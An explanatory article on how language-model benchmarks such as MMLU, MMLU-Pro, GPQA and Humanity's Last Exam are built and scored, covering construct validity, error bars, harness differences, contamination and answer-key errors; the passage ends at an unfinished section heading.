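# How benchmarks for language-model reasoning, maths, coding and function calling are built, and how they come to misrepresent general capability

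## What a benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and people now use these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Developers give each model the same tasks, count the successes and publish the result, usually as a percentage. This lets outsiders compare systems whose inner workings they cannot easily inspect. Benchmarks also have some legal weight, because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists them among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the Act's systemic-risk class (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

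Someone who wants a model to prepare tax returns needs to know how well it will do on returns it hasn't seen, and a score on a public set of maths problems is only indirect evidence of that. Kearns observes that researchers still tend to report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. The broadest interpretation is that a score is a sign of general capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks unlike those in the benchmark, including real work. Whether a particular score supports that conclusion depends on how people built and scored the benchmark, and on what model developers did with it afterwards.

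### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning behind a benchmark as a chain. The builders start with an ability they want to measure, which the paper calls a phenomenon. They turn it into a task that a model can attempt and choose a metric, the rule that converts marked answers into a score. They then use the score to support a claim about the ability.

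One example is GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school maths word problems. The ability it is meant to test is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to read a problem and give a short answer. The metric is exact match, which means that a program awards the point only if the model's final answer agrees with the correct one. The claim, in its modest form, is that a model with a higher score is better at multi-step reasoning of this kind.

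Any step in this chain can fail. A word problem takes reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose points. GSM8K's creators anticipated this and gave their own model a calculator. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, so a remembered answer scores the same as a derived one. The claim can also be broader than the task supports. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation from maths problems to logical reasoning.

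An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. The answer key is the standard for marking a response, which can be a number, a letter or, for a programming item, a set of tests that the model's code has to pass. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompt (the instructions the model receives), any tools, the limits on time and length, and the code that extracts the final answer from the response.

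A different harness can change a score even when the model is the same. If one laboratory supplies a calculator for GSM8K and another does not, their scores are hard to compare, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program works out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), recommends the same scoring rules for all models but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. A score from a prompt that suits a model badly is poor evidence of what the model could do with a better one. However, when prompts differ, the score partly reflects the effort and skill of whoever wrote the prompt.

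Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so this can happen without any intent to cheat. The usual defence is a held-out set of items that the benchmark's owners keep from the public, and ideally from model developers, until scoring. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme based on this principle, which will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

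A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer tell them apart. Saturated benchmarks can still stay in use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily models produce abusive text. By 2023 it could no longer separate several versions of OpenAI's GPT, but safety researchers kept using it beyond 2024.

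### Construct validity

Psychologists call a trait a construct if it can't be measured directly, as height can. Openness to experience is one example, and a questionnaire captures it only indirectly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct that the test is meant to measure. It depends on the claim that the score is used to support, so the same benchmark can have a good deal of validity for a narrow claim and very little for a broad one, as with GSM8K.

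A benchmark has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K's problems cover school arithmetic fairly well but mathematics as a whole rather badly, since mathematics also includes geometry and proof. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating marking creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can score easily, at the expense of those the evaluator cares about.

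Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere, especially in real use. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school maths competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that students can work with by hand. A benchmark made only of AIME questions would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have found harder.

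Tests of the same ability have convergent validity if their results agree. Kearns gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, both collections of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. This agreement alone does not show that the models have a distinctly mathematical ability. If MATH scores followed scores on a history quiz just as closely, a general tendency to do well on benchmarks would explain the results equally well. The tests would then lack what psychologists call discriminant validity.

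A score can also lose validity because of the attention it attracts. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a study of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had already made the point about schools in 1976, writing that achievement tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

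Language models' benchmark scores can rise faster than their abilities without anyone being dishonest. A laboratory might try ten ways of training a model and keep whichever scores highest on a popular benchmark. Part of the winner's lead will come from real skill and part from a lucky fit to the peculiarities of the benchmark's items. Other laboratories do the same, and they copy the methods that seem to work. Bean and colleagues argue that years of such selection amount to contamination even if no model ever sees the items in training. The size of the gap between score and ability can't be derived from Goodhart's law and has to be determined for each benchmark.

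### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, studied how well benchmark builders attend to these matters. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences: three on machine learning, covering 2018 to 2024, and three on language processing, covering 2020 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screen dropped one of the nine that a human judge would have kept.

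Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", as contested, because either rival definitions exist or no clear one does. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query for a question in plain English. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its target.

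These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement over 30 questions averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would produce. That is moderate, but agreement varied widely between questions. It was 0.317 on whether a definition was contested, 0.305 on whether a paper gave evidence of validity, and 0.146 on how closely the task resembled real use. On that last question, the reviewers' answers matched for fewer than a third of the papers. The "under 10%" is therefore best read as a sign that fully realistic tasks were uncommon, rather than as a measured proportion.

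The reviewers did agree closely (0.854) on whether the authors' claims were consistent with the scope of their own definition, and found that they were in all but 18 cases. The coding supports the conclusion that definitions were often vague and evidence of validity was often missing, which leaves later readers free to take a score for more than its authors claimed. A summary of the review by Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), also titled *Measuring what matters*, opens with a harsher verdict than the coding supports, that most benchmarks "don't measure what matters".

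The sample stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Practice may have improved since then, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in early 2026, still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### How much of a score is chance

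The lack of statistics is probably the easiest of these gaps to fill. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items. What one would like to know is p, the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. The benchmark gives an estimate of p from n items. An item marked right or wrong scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The mean of n independent items has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

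SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice, the observed score is substituted for p. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. For a model that scores 90% on 30 items, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and the interval runs from 79% to just over 100%.

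No model can get more than 100% of the pool right, so the method fails in the second case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this approximation is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items and usually understates the uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The worst case is a perfect score, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. This would imply that a model with 30 right answers out of 30 could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from roughly 74% to 97% for a score of 90% on 30 items.

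Comparing two models takes more precision than scoring one. If both score about 80% on separate draws of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap of less than 5 points could easily be chance. Miller recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference item by item, because models tend to get the same items wrong. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.8 points, and a gap of 3.5 points is enough to suggest a real difference.

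All of this assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Several questions may share one passage, or several problems one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The simple formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats both samples as 100 independent problems.

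The benchmark can be treated as a sample from a larger pool of questions or as only the 500 items it contains. NIST's *New Report* (2026) allows for both views by separating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy carries less uncertainty because the set of questions is fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ across similar questions remains weak. Anyone who reads a score as a sign of ability is making a claim about generalised accuracy.

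Even then, the standard error covers only chance, chiefly in the choice of items. It does not cover errors in the answer key or contamination. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score about 95%, and adding items with the same error rate will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If contamination has let a model memorise the answers to 100 of the 500 items, and it can solve 75% of the rest, it will score 80%. The standard error will be 1.8 points, as before, and the interval from 76.5% to 83.5% will not contain the 75% that the model can actually solve.

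## MMLU: multitask accuracy measured by multiple choice

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because models had matched human scores on two popular sets of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release, but were still far behind people at understanding language as a whole.

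MMLU uses questions from exams written for people. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them by hand from free online sources. They include practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. Of the 15,908 questions, five per subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 are for adjusting a model's settings, and 14,079 make up the test.

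The headline result is the share of test questions the model gets right. Blind guessing gives 25%. When every question counts equally, a subject's weight depends on how many free practice questions the students who compiled the test found. Professional law has 1,534 test questions and abstract algebra has 100, so law counts for about fifteen times as much.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a model would need extensive world knowledge and expert-level problem-solving ability to do well on MMLU. They estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam statistics existed and educated guesses elsewhere. This estimate is for a group of specialists, each answering questions in their own field. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%.

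The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions stayed close to 25%. Oddly, the largest version scored higher on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). People who can pass a college medical exam can nearly always do elementary arithmetic, and examiners rely on such regularities when they infer general competence from a hundred questions. GPT-3 did not follow this pattern, so an exam that works well for people may support much weaker conclusions about a model.

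### From prompt to mark

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a chemistry question about bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The options are (A) a colourless gas, (B) a red-brown volatile liquid, (C) a colourless volatile liquid and (D) a yellow metallic solid. The correct answer is B.

The prompt usually opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject. The five worked examples follow with their answers, then the bromine question and its options, and finally the word "Answer:". The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives 5% to "B", 3% to "C", 1% each to "A" and "D", and 30% to "Bromine".

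The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of only the four letters, and B has the highest, so the model gets the point. HELM, the Stanford test software described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, has the model write its answer and checks whether it matches the key. With the same probabilities, the model would most likely write "Bromine" and get no point.

Both scoring rules are defensible. Comparing letter probabilities gives credit to a model that favours the right option but hasn't learned the answer format, which probably makes weak models look better than they are. It also requires access to the probabilities, which companies with closed models do not always provide. Reading the letter the model writes is closer to how people use a model, but it tests whether the model can follow the format as well as whether it knows the subject. The worked examples reduce the difference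 between the two rules by showing the model the answer format.

### One model, three scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard, investigated by testing the same models with three harnesses. Some of the results, from its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, are below as percentages.

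| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The leaderboard used the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory. With this harness, LLaMA-65B's score fell by about 15 points, putting it behind Falcon-40B, while GPT-NeoX-20B's rose from roughly chance level to 33.3%. The standard error for a score of 64% on 14,000 questions is about 0.4 points, so random variation in the choice of questions can't explain any of these changes.

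The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's version, for instance, left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The marking differed more. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, meaning the letter plus the text after it. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. Six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.016, while three tokens at 0.4 each give 0.064, so the shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens would reverse the result.

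The harness also seems to have had a bug. Participants in a Hugging Face discussion traced part of the problem to how it split the prompt and answer into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. After two corrections to the code, one participant reported that the scores looked normal. The 15-point gap therefore reflects both a different marking rule and a probable bug, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

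EleutherAI's contributors changed their MMLU code to resemble the original, but discrepancies continued elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside testers who measured 65.22% for a Gemini model that Google had reported at 71.8%, both with five worked examples. It adds that developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. MMLU scores are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with the harness, meaning the evaluation code and prompts, that produced it.

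### Changing the order of the answers

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change the knowledge needed to answer it. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Gupta and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options while keeping the letters in place, and counted how often each model was right in both the original and the shuffled order. Every model they tested scored lower on this measure than on the original test. The drops ranged from 5.0 points (6.2% of the original score) to 14.9 points (27.2%), which implies original scores of about 80% and 55%.

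Some of the loss may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than sensitivity to order, because a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in both orders. Suppose a model reliably answers a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score in one order is k + (1 − k)/4. Its expected share of questions right in both orders is k + (1 − k)/16, because a guess has to succeed twice. The difference is 3(1 − k)/16.

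For a model that starts at 80%, k is about 0.73 and the expected loss is 5 points, which is what the experiment found. For one that starts at 55%, k is 0.4 and the expected loss is about 11 points, somewhat less than the observed 14.9. Real models don't guess entirely at random, and some may favour one letter, so this calculation can't separate luck from that preference. Either way, the ordinary score overstates the share of questions a model can answer dependably, which could be as low as 40% for a model that scores 55%.

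In the most extreme case that Gupta and colleagues describe, the accuracy of Mistral-7B-instruct, a small model, on the moral scenarios questions fell from 31.4% to 7.1% when it had to answer correctly in both orders. Blind guessing would give 25% in one order and 6.25% in both, so the model had shown almost no ability on these questions even before the reordering. Accuracy also dropped sharply in subjects such as abstract algebra and high-school physics, but changed less in US history and professional law.

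*When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that models' rankings on MMLU and similar tests were also highly sensitive to small details such as the order of the answer options.

### Errors in the key and the ceiling they imply

Some MMLU questions have the wrong answer in the key, and others have no right answer at all. To count them, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) used fourteen experts, who examined 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key gave that option. They looked for each question's original source where they could, but judged for themselves whether to accept its answer. The resulting set of 5,700 annotated questions is called MMLU-Redux.

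Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed, after weighting the subjects by size. Sampling error alone makes that estimate uncertain by about one percentage point either way. Three annotators checked how well they agreed on whether a question was flawed at all in five error-prone subjects. Their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 1 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect.

Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions checked, including 33 with a wrong answer key. Many of the wrong keys are for simple questions, which suggests that something went wrong when the collectors copied them from a textbook. But virology has only 166 test questions, so it accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the 6.49% overall error rate. Professional law contributes about 2 points, because 18% of its much larger set is flawed. Most of the flawed law questions have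 more than one correct answer.

The practical ceiling for an honest score on MMLU is near 98%. The questions a capable model should get wrong are those with a wrong answer key (1.42% of the total) or no correct option (0.62%). Counting every flawed question as a miss would lower the ceiling to about 93.5%, but that is too strict, because a capable model can often work out what an unclear question means and will sometimes pick the keyed option when two are correct.

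To score above that, a model has to choose factually wrong options that match the answer key. It may do this by luck on a few questions, but if it does so regularly, the most likely explanation is contamination. A score between 93.5% and 98% is harder to interpret, and the model's results on the flawed questions alone are more informative.

Gema and colleagues found that models scored about as well on the flawed questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, or better, which they thought might be a sign of memorisation. The evidence is thin because the sample had only 18 flawed questions in professional law and 13 in formal logic. Most of these had several correct answers, so a model could match the answer key without having seen it.

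Hendrycks and colleagues had also looked for memorisation in GPT-3 another way. Memorised text is highly predictable to a model, so if memorised questions were raising the score, accuracy should have been higher in subjects with more predictable questions. Instead, the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them. This is reassuring about GPT-3, but the test compares whole subjects and could miss a few scattered memorised questions. The result also doesn't apply to models trained after MMLU had been public for years.

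Flawed questions can also distort rankings, though some of the most dramatic examples rest on few questions. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set and joint first after the flawed questions were removed. Only 43 questions remained, and the top ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, a range too narrow to show which model is better at virology.

### MMLU-Pro

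By 2024, stalled scores among the leading models were a more pressing problem for MMLU than errors in its answer key. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later most leading models were still at 86% or 87%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) suggested that errors in the data had lowered the highest achievable score and that the best models had reached it. The MMLU-Redux estimate only partly supports this, because a model at 87% misses 13% of the questions, and flawed questions can account for at most about half of those misses.

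MMLU-Pro, a replacement for MMLU, has 12,032 questions in 14 broad fields. It keeps only the MMLU questions that at most four of eight small models answered correctly, a filter that removed 42% of the total. It also includes harder science and mathematics problems from other collections. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to raise the usual number of options from four to ten, and human experts reviewed the result with help from another model.

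The review was necessary because selecting questions that small models get wrong tends to concentrate errors, since those questions include broken ones as well as hard ones. Among the MMLU questions, reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions that were unsuitable for other reasons. They also found 1,953 options marked as wrong that were right, mostly among the newly written options. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors survived into MMLU-Pro.

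Scores were 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. If GPT-4o guessed blindly at every question it couldn't answer, going from four options to ten would lower its score by only about 2 points, so the rest of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

MMLU-Pro also spread the leading models further apart. GPT-4o was about 1 point ahead of GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU and 9 points ahead on MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts on both benchmarks. MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by 11 in the worst case, while MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 2 points and at most 3.7.

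Working through a problem in writing before answering, known as chain of thought, raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 87.2% to 88.7% on MMLU. The smaller Llama-3-8B did worse on MMLU when it reasoned first, falling from 66.6% to 62.7%. This is fairly good evidence that most MMLU questions test recall and that MMLU-Pro requires more calculation and reasoning.

Chain of thought also makes marking more complicated, because the harness has to find the chosen letter in a long response. MMLU-Pro's software searches for set phrases such as "answer is (B)" and picks an option at random if it finds none. About one in ten responses without such a phrase will therefore earn a point.

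### The record and the position in 2026

The main argument for MMLU is how useful it was in its first few years. It covered far more subjects than earlier benchmarks, and a computer could mark it without human judges. The rise from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 is much larger than faulty answer keys, answer order or even the worst discrepancy between evaluation harnesses could produce. MMLU ranked those two models correctly and at little cost. It was never precise enough to support claims about a lead of one or two points, although leaderboards encourage such claims.

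Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* argues that critics exaggerated the leaderboard's harm. Its author, who was involved in the leaderboard's early days, describes it as a way for developers to find promising models and doubts that many users were meaningfully misled. This is a fair defence of a rough first filter, but the score still doesn't measure how useful a model will be.

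Hugging Face eventually replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks, including MMLU. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models were reaching baseline human performance, some newer models showed signs of having been trained on benchmark questions or very similar material, and some benchmarks, MMLU in particular, contained errors. Some models moved by as many as 59 places in the rankings, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Because several benchmarks changed at once, these moves can't be attributed to MMLU alone.

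The same score can also mean different things at different times. Schmon's *Measuring the Ruler* argues that a benchmark supports a claim about ability only for systems on which someone has validated it, and uses MMLU as an example. GPT-3 was built before MMLU existed, so its developers could not have tuned it to the test. Later developers could choose training data and methods with MMLU in mind, so 70% from a later model is weaker evidence of broad knowledge than 70% would have been from GPT-3.

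*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the original MMLU as increasingly too easy for the strongest models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the answers of 4,272 models from an archived version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. The models' mean accuracy was below 50% on most items in subjects such as abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, so MMLU can still distinguish between weaker models.

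Researchers also continue to use MMLU-Pro. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used all 12,032 questions to study whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* made a harder variant by adding more wrong options. GPT-4o led with 72.6% in 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 have probably left little room for improvement. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, so the problem is not limited to MMLU. One response to saturation has been to write questions that are difficult even for specialists, as the builders of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam did.

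## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen to be hard

MMLU's compilers collected questions from existing exams for people. For GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), specialists wrote new questions that were meant to be hard, and the organisers removed those that proved too easy. GPQA's organisers tested difficulty by checking whether people from outside the field failed a question, while HLE's checked whether language models failed it, which helps to explain why HLE's answer key has so many errors.

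### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023, with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist writes each question, a second specialist in the same field answers it and comments on it, and the writer revises it. A third specialist then answers the revised version. Finally, skilled people from other fields try the question with unrestricted access to the web.

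According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. The non-experts answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour on the average question. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, gives the experts' score as 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. About a quarter of their answers still conflict with the answer key, and the score doesn't show how many of these conflicts come from expert errors rather than faulty questions.

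The Diamond subset was meant to keep only the trustworthy questions. It consists of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, although a question could also qualify if an expert got it wrong but then understood the mistake. Because of this exception, LabIndex can list expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3% rather than 100%.

A wrong answer key is unlikely to survive this process, since other specialists would have to make the same mistake as the writer. But Diamond no longer gives a fair comparison between models and people, because the organisers used those same people's answers to choose its questions. Readers also mix up the figures for Diamond and the larger collection. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue from a company that tests models, gives the experts' 65% on the larger collection as their score on Diamond.

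GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and the best models now score close to 100%. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists 96.4% on Diamond for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from a run by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 95.45% for Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 95.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error at this level is about 1.4 points, and these scores are too close to show which model is best. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

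LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that scores 96.4% misses only about 7 questions, so if the estimate is right, it matched the answer key on at least 9 of the 16. Random guessing would match about 4. The estimate may be too high, or most of these questions may have flaws that leave the intended answer recognisable. The model may also have memorised part of the key, which has been public since 2023.

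### Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI organised HLE. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes an open call to specialists with a prize pool of $500,000. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and the organisers' software put the question to several leading models. The software rejected questions that the models answered correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. About 70,000 attempts yielded roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed.

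Human experts reviewed the remaining questions, and the organisers eventually chose 2,500 public questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to Scale Labs, the organisers also removed questions that models with web search could answer, and replaced some of them with questions from a backup pool. They keep another set of questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public ones or tuned it to them.

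### What filtering by model failure does

Like the filter behind MMLU-Pro, HLE's filter doesn't distinguish hard questions from questions with a wrong answer key. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong key, and the model used as a filter matches that key on only 2 of the 50, whatever its ability. The table shows what remains after the filter removes every question on which the model agreed with the key.

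| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 60% | 380 | 48 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 48 | 72% |

The contributors made the same number of mistakes in every row. The error rate rises because the filter discards sound questions and keeps nearly all the broken ones, and it rises faster as the filter model improves. Expert review helps, but a better filter model leaves reviewers with a higher proportion of wrong keys to catch. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and lost no sound questions, 6% of the remaining keys would be wrong in the 60% row and 20% in the 90% row.

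Ambiguous questions also pass the filter, because a model may choose a reasonable reading that the writer didn't intend and be marked wrong. HLE offered prizes, which gave contributors a motive to keep rewording a question until the models failed, and vague wording can cause that failure just as well as a deeper problem can.

The filter also artificially lowers the first scores. In the second row, the model matched the answer key on 572 of the original 1,000 questions, but it would score zero on the finished exam if it gave the same answers again. Answers vary between runs, so the models used to filter HLE scored a little above zero, but below 10%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores were "partially by design". A new model with the same ability would probably do better, because its mistakes would fall on different questions. Some of the early progress on HLE therefore came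 from the filter, and the first scores were poor evidence of how far models were from expert knowledge.

### The audits

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

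Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures from their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set and about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. A disputed answer may still be correct, because the reviewer or published paper that contradicts it can be wrong. But 15.4% is still about 385 questions, and it is more than twice the 6.5% of MMLU questions that reviewers judged flawed.

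A team at Alibaba then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. One revision that did affect it concerned speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. Solvers had to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave a figure below 1, because rounding differs slightly between computations on a graphics chip. A token's chance of acceptance is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, capped at 1, so for identical models it is exactly 1. The original answer might be right for a real machine, but solvers couldn't tell that the question was about one.

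Correcting the exam raised GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the whole gain came from these changed questions, they must make up about 26% of the total (9.95/38.04). The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models with published figures. About a quarter of HLE's text questions therefore seem to have needed a correction that could affect the mark. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both versions, with 40.4% before the corrections and 48.2% after.

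The most severe assessment is in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists examined 98 HLE questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the marking in 4 and the model in only 8. After they removed the flawed questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Nearly all of that rise comes from shortening the exam. The first score is on 202 questions and the second on 116, so the model solved the equivalent of about 96 questions before the correction and 91 after it. The physicists had good reasons for each removal, but they checked only questions the model had failed, so any wrong answer in the key that the model happened to match is still there. HLE's builders had selected in the opposite direction, by removing questions that models got right. Checking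 a random sample of all 202 questions would give a better estimate of the key's error rate.

By late 2026, Artificial Analysis had marked the original HLE as "Legacy" and moved to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the set a 10% weight in the company's overall index. Models answer in their own words, without tools, and another language model grades each answer against the key. For a model that gets half the questions right, cutting the set from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. This small loss of precision is worth accepting if the smaller set removes most of the questions with wrong answers in the key.

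### When the model is better than the key

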